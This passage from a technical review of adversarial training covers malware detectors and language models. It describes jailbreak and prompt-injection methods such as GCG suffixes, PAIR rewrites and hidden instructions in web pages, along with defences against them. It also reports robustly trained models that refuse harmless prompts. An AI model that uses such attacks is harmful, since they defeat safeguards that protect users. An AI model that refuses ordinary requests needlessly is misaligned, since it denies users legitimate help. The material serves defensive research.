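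Another option is meta-learning, in which one part of a system learns how best to train another. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that trains a second model to generate noise that helps the first resist attacks under several norms. They report that it raised the CIFAR-10 score from 21.4% to 51.1%. The size of that gain is doubtful, because a network of the same design in their own results scored 45.8% after plain L2 training, and the improvement over that network is about five points.

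The conflict between norms remained an active problem in 2025. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, argue that it is partly a result of making one network pursue every goal at the same time. They train separate copies of a network, for example one on L-infinity attacks, one on L2 attacks and one on clean images. After each step, a shared network's weights move slightly towards a weighted average of the specialists' weights:

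$$\theta_{\text{shared}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{shared}} + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_\infty + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big)$$

This is the version with two specialists, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Once training is well under way, the specialists periodically restart from the shared weights, which keeps them from drifting so far apart that their average becomes useless. Wang and colleagues report that the method reduced both the conflict between norms and the loss of clean accuracy, with the same network size and an ordinary loss function. If so, part of the shortfall that Tramèr and Boneh measured came from how they combined the attacks, and a larger network is not the only way to reduce it.

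### Feature vectors and working programs

For malware, the designer must first work out what changes are possible. A detector usually converts a file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe it. In the Android data set Drebin, each number is 1 or 0 and records whether an app has some property, such as permission to use the camera or a call to a particular system function. An attack on the feature vector changes these numbers directly. An attack on the real file changes the app, and the detector then computes a new vector from it.

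The two can differ greatly. Changing a 1 to 0 may mean deleting code that the malware needs, and inserting one piece of code may change many numbers at once. Some vectors correspond to no working app. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a realistic attack: the attacker must be able to make the change, the malware must still do its job, the app must look plausible on inspection, and the change must survive any processing before detection. An L0 budget can't express any of these conditions.

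Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) got a discouraging result in an early test of retraining on such data, reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They attacked networks trained on Drebin, a dataset with 129,013 apps and 545,333 features. The attack used the gradient to find the feature whose addition would do most to make an app look harmless, added it, and repeated this up to 20 times. It modified feature vectors rather than the apps themselves, but could only add entries found in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. A malware author could make most of these changes by adding a line to that file.

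The researchers then continued training networks with two layers of 200 units on 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples. For a network whose training batches were 30% malware, 100 examples cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to as much as 79%. For a network trained on batches of half malware, the rate fell only with 250 examples, from 69% to 68%.

These results are weak evidence against adversarial training. Grosse and colleagues did only one round of retraining, with a single additional batch, so the network had little opportunity to respond to new attacks. Chance may also account for much of the difference, since elsewhere they report a success rate of 63% against a network with the same design and share of malware, ten points below the starting figure in the retraining test.

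Their results before retraining do not suggest that network size was the main problem. They tried one to four layers with 10 to 300 units each and saw no clear link between a network's design and its resistance to the attack. With 40% malware in each batch, the attack succeeded 56% of the time against two layers of 10 units, 64% against two layers of 200 and 63% against four layers of 200.

### Retraining on real apps

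Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, compared the two kinds of training example directly. They repeatedly attacked 40 malicious apps, added the results to the training data and retrained the detector. One version of each detector was trained on modified apps and two others on altered feature vectors. One vector attack changed the most useful feature at each step, and the other flipped features at random. The final test used 100 other malicious apps, all modified as real files.

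The table gives the share of modified apps that each detector still caught. The SVM and the neural network use Drebin's features. The random forest uses MaMaDroid's features, which describe how often code in one part of an app calls code in another.

| Detector and attack on the real app | No retraining | Retrained on real apps | Retrained on vectors, greedy attack | Retrained on vectors, random attack |
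|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, permissions hidden | 42% | 88% | 53% | 55% |
| Neural network, permissions hidden | 61% | 88% | 50% | 62% |
| Neural network, suspicious code hidden | 77% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Neural network, text encrypted | 84% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Random forest, code moved at random | 0% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest, code moved using statistics | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

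The attack that hid permissions put each request under a different tag in the manifest. The app could still ask for the permission, but the detector no longer picked it up. Retraining on real apps made a large difference against this attack, while retraining on greedily changed vectors left the neural network more vulnerable than before. With 100 test apps, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, so the results for hidden code and encrypted text show little difference between the methods. Encrypting text often doesn't change Drebin's features, so retraining has little to correct.

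The mismatch was most extreme for the random forest. Moving code from one part of an app to another changes many call frequencies in a coordinated way. Attacks that altered the frequencies one at a time never produced that pattern, and detectors trained on those attacks caught none of the modified apps. After retraining on as few as 40 real apps, the detectors caught most of the modified apps, and their performance on unmodified apps changed little.

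Differences in capacity cannot explain these gaps, because each row compares versions of the same detector. With hidden permissions, the linear SVM and the neural network both reached 88%, and the SVM gained more. This is a clear exception to Bhagoji and colleagues' claim that retraining does very little for linear SVMs, although a fixed trick with permissions is easier to defend against than an attacker who recomputes the best change against each new classifier.

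Robustness also carried over between real attacks when they affected the same part of an app. A random forest retrained on either way of moving code resisted both equally well. But when Berger and colleagues retrained the neural network on hidden code or encrypted text, its detection rate for apps with hidden permissions was seven percentage points lower than the original network's. Training on one realistic attack therefore does not guarantee protection against another.

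### When unrealistic examples are enough

Training on altered feature vectors sometimes protects against real attacks. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong et al., 2019) found that it protected PDF malware detectors that examine a file's content but had limited effect on those that examine its structure. Results improved considerably when the simulated attacker could not change features the malware needs to work. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2023) compared training on unrealistic and realistic examples in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Unrealistic examples were as effective as realistic ones in some cases and brought only a limited improvement in others.

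These findings are consistent with those of Berger and colleagues if robustness depends on whether the training examples move features in the same directions as a real attack. A detector trained on impossible vectors can still learn not to rely on features that real attackers also change, but it learns nothing about changes that the simulated attack never makes. Excluding impossible changes from training can also help because a detector that defends against them may give up reliable features that no real attacker could have altered.

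### The available changes and the search through them

In malware research, a new attack often combines a new kind of change with a new way of choosing among changes, so it is hard to tell which made it succeed. McFadden and colleagues separated them by giving every attack the same set of changes. Each change inserts a self-contained piece of code from a harmless Android app, which adds features without removing any and keeps the malware working.

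The REPLICANT attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. At each step it either inserts another piece of code or submits the app to the detector, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless". The program trains on a substitute detector, then applies what it has learned to new apps and targets. Across seven detectors and three sets of features, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average.

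For adversarial training, they used a white-box version of REPLICANT and compared it with APG, an older white-box attack. Both attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against detectors trained on REPLICANT's examples. Detectors trained on APG's examples were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Both attacks used the same pieces of code, so the difference came from how well each attack searched, as it does when a network is trained on FGSM examples and then attacked with PGD.

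A better search could not make up for changes missing from training. When McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker pieces of code that the defender had not used in training, the protection diminished as the attacker's collection grew. A larger epsilon does not describe this difference, because the new attacks can insert different code without inserting more of it. The old and new attacks can therefore be equal in size when measured by the number of inserted features, just as a change that the network has learned to ignore and one that was absent from its training can fit within the same L-infinity budget.

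Malware detectors also have to change over time, because both malicious and harmless apps evolve. A common solution is active learning, in which analysts label the most informative new apps and the detector trains on them. McFadden and colleagues found that this restored an adversarially trained detector's accuracy on newer apps but weakened its robustness. A version of active learning designed to preserve robustness kept the detector both accurate on newer apps and robust. A detector in use therefore needs adversarial training for as long as attackers' methods and the apps keep changing.

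## Adversarial training of language models

Text, like malware, has no natural norm. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by 0.1. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the list. Every swap then measures √2 in the L2 norm, however similar the two tokens are in meaning.

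Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak alters such a request until the model complies. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for a user.

Limits on these attacks can cap the number of tokens the attacker adds, often as a suffix after the request, or the attacker's computation. The token cap works like an L0 budget. The computation cap matters because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token suffixes, and the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. More repetitions make the attack stronger without lengthening the suffix.

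### Training on internal representations

Running GCG throughout training takes a lot of computation. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that gradients cannot pass through the step that turns text into tokens. They can reach the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model converts its tokens into, so the training attack can shift embeddings slightly, as PGD shifts pixels.

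Latent adversarial training extends this idea to later layers. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model up to the attacked layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ more likely and a harmless answer $y$ less likely, and training adjusts the weights to reverse this. The attack took 16 PGD steps and targeted the embeddings and three later layers.

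An L2 budget of 6 inside a model does not translate into a clear limit on changes to the text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) removes the size limit and restricts its embedding attack only by the number of steps. Almost none of the shifted embeddings match any real text, much as many altered feature vectors match no working app. Still, the paper cites earlier work in which training on embedding attacks made models considerably more robust to attacks on real tokens, with orders of magnitude less computation.

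### Model size and the cost of robustness

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) carried out the first large public study of how size affects the robustness of language models. They used ten Pythia models, which share a design and a training set of 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers so that each answer would be clearly right or wrong. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

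Each classifier learned one of six tasks from 20,000 examples. The tasks were to detect spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and decide which of two words was longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

All three attacks added a suffix to the input. One repeatedly drew ten random tokens until the model made a mistake, GCG optimised ten tokens, and BEAST added 25 tokens one at a time. Howe and colleagues measured each attack's success rate on examples the model had classified correctly before the attack. They estimated computation at two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token the model processes, plus four more to calculate gradients. They often expressed the total as a fraction of the computation used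 to pretrain the model, so that a given number of attack steps is the same fraction for a small Pythia model as for a large one.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) also found no significant link between size and robustness, but it compared only seven models. With so small a sample, the correlation of −0.64 could still reflect a real effect.

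In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with GCG, added the attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. Like Li and colleagues' retraining method for spam filters, this keeps old attacks in the training set. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of clean accuracy. Even a model with 7.6 million parameters could learn to resist ten-token suffixes on these tasks.

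Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation that larger models used more in total. Models that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not widen, so extra capacity did not proportionally increase the benefit of adversarial training.

Protection also held when the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice the maximum in training. How well it carried over to other attacks varied:

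- Training on GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, which was a weaker attack in these tests.
- Training on random suffixes gave limited protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.
- When the attacker inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
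- When the attacker put the tokens at the start, no model was reliably protected.

The last two attacks added as many tokens as the training attack, so a token budget, like an L-infinity budget, leaves out much of what matters about an attack.

### Attackers' and defenders' computation

Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs as the designer uses more computation for adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would have more than enough. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

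Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that attackers do not find more efficient methods. Defenders could also become more efficient by training on embedding attacks, which take less computation than the GCG attacks Howe and colleagues used. The slope does not show which side uses more computation in total, because a designer trains the model once while an attacker has to run the attack for every input.

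### Training on short suffixes

One can treat the length of a suffix as the counterpart of epsilon, training on short suffixes and testing on longer ones. Fu and colleagues argue that to protect against a suffix of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows with $\sqrt{M}$. Doubling the training length would then quadruple the length of suffix that the model is protected against.

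Like Zhang and colleagues' bound for in-context learning, their theorem concerns linear regression with one layer of linear attention. The attacker appends $M$ examples to the $N$ already in the prompt and can move each added example by a fixed L2 distance. With $d$ features, the error under attack is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

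The last term stays constant if $M_{\text{test}}$ grows with the square of $M_{\text{train}}$, because adversarial training shrinks the model's weights, as a ridge penalty does. When the attack dominates, the weights shrink roughly like $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and the squared error that an attack causes shrinks like $1/M_{\text{train}}^4$. That error grows only like $M_{\text{test}}^2$ as the test suffix gets longer.

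Smaller weights also weaken the model's ordinary predictions, and the theorem does not show that the robust model is still useful. No attack can affect a model that answers zero to every question, and the exact bound behind this formula is always at least four times that model's error. The result is better evidence about how risk grows with suffix length than about how well a trained model performs.

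Fu and colleagues trained five chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For all five models, GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with a correlation above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success rates by at least 30%, even against suffixes of 120 tokens. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

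Any formula that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably fit fairly well, so the correlation does not show that the square root is the right form. The relationship was significant for only some models with two of the other suffix attacks, and it mostly disappeared with two more because adversarial training had cut their success to nearly zero.

Protection extended much further beyond the training budget here than on MNIST, where accuracy fell sharply just above the training epsilon. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore meaningless suffixes of any length. Another is that the tests understate the danger of long suffixes. GCG searches only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, and that fraction shrinks with every added token, whereas PGD appears to come close to finding the most damaging change to a small image.

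Longer training suffixes did not help against every attack. In an attack called PAIR, a second language model rewrites the whole request. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B was 84% without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Suffix length is a useful counterpart to epsilon only for attacks that add suffixes.

### Attacks absent from training

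Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training on text often fails because it covers too few ways of making a request. A model may resist an optimised suffix but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. They therefore used a diffusion language model to write varied prompts that would naturally lead to harmful answers. Such a model can fill in a prompt to suit a given answer. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each kind of harm and attacked their embeddings during training.

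The table gives attack success rates against Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks worked.

| Training | GCG suffix | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent attacks | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
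| Embedding attacks and GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on embedding attacks protected the model very well against random variations but hardly at all against generated prompts. Training on generated prompts alone left it weak against random variations. Combining the two worked best overall, but the 32% result does not measure robustness to an unforeseen attack, because the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the test prompts.

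These figures also depend heavily on how researchers run the attacks. In Hu and colleagues' own tests of their model based on Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded on 18% of requests. When Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested the released model in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, attacks succeeded on 44%. Much of the difference came from PAIR, which succeeded 35% of the time in their tests and 0% in the original ones.

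Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that this model had mostly learned to repeat a single refusal. When they sampled 100,000 responses to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. If they supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied but more often broke off or produced irrelevant text.

Their alternative trains the model on its own answers. The model responds to an attacked request, while a frozen copy is given the original request and the answer so far. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The model therefore learns to abandon a harmful answer it has started, if the copy would. On Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded to 14%, and the model could still refuse after a compliant opening.

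### Needless refusals

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, much as the smallest MNIST networks resisted every attack by giving the same answer to every input. Researchers check for excessive refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In Hu and colleagues' tests, their method reduced how often Llama-3-8B complied with these prompts from 66.0% to 46.4%. The model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam hardly changed, so such exams can fail to detect excessive refusal.

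In tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-14B complied with 84.0% of harmless prompts, Hu and colleagues' version with 50.0%, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues' more robust version with 31.2%. This last model refused 68% of prompts that used a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, compared with 8% for the original. One of its responses described stopping a computer program as inappropriate, then explained how to do it. The model would have refused more harmless prompts without a term in the training loss that preserves normal answers to them. In a one-round test on Llama-3-8B, compliance was 75.6% with this term and zero without it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent robustness could come from refusing more broadly.

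*CHASE* (2026) found a similar pattern after training a model against attacks discovered through reinforcement learning. The defended model complied with more than 60% of harmless factual prompts but refused more than 70% of harmless prompts involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Jailbreaks often use fictional settings, so the model had learned a rule that works against attackers but also makes it refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

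### Developers' reports

Developers have concentrated on prompt injection because their models increasingly act on users' behalf. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that hidden instructions can make a model mishandle a user's data or permissions. In December 2025, OpenAI put an adversarially trained model into its Atlas browser after automated tests found a new class of injections. The company said prompt injection would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

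In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to obey trusted instructions when less trusted text contradicts them. A second language model repeatedly attacked the current version and revised its attacks in response. Simple programs graded the answers, and some tasks penalised needless refusals. Robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the benefit extended beyond the automated attacks in training.

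The training modestly reduced the model's general performance. Its score on one external test of needless refusals fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and its science and mathematics scores held steady. But its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The attacker in that study did not learn from one round to the next. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker as well in *GPT-Red*, because models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks. They rewarded the attacker for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. An attack earned no reward if it changed something a real attacker could not control, which avoids the unrealistic examples that often weaken malware training. The attacker faced many different defenders so that it would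 not merely exploit the quirks of one. The training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI then used the attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, the model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and attributed the gains to real resistance rather than more refusals.

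Results were less impressive on some other measures. Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI said only that their success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. The Decoder reported that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still worked. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.
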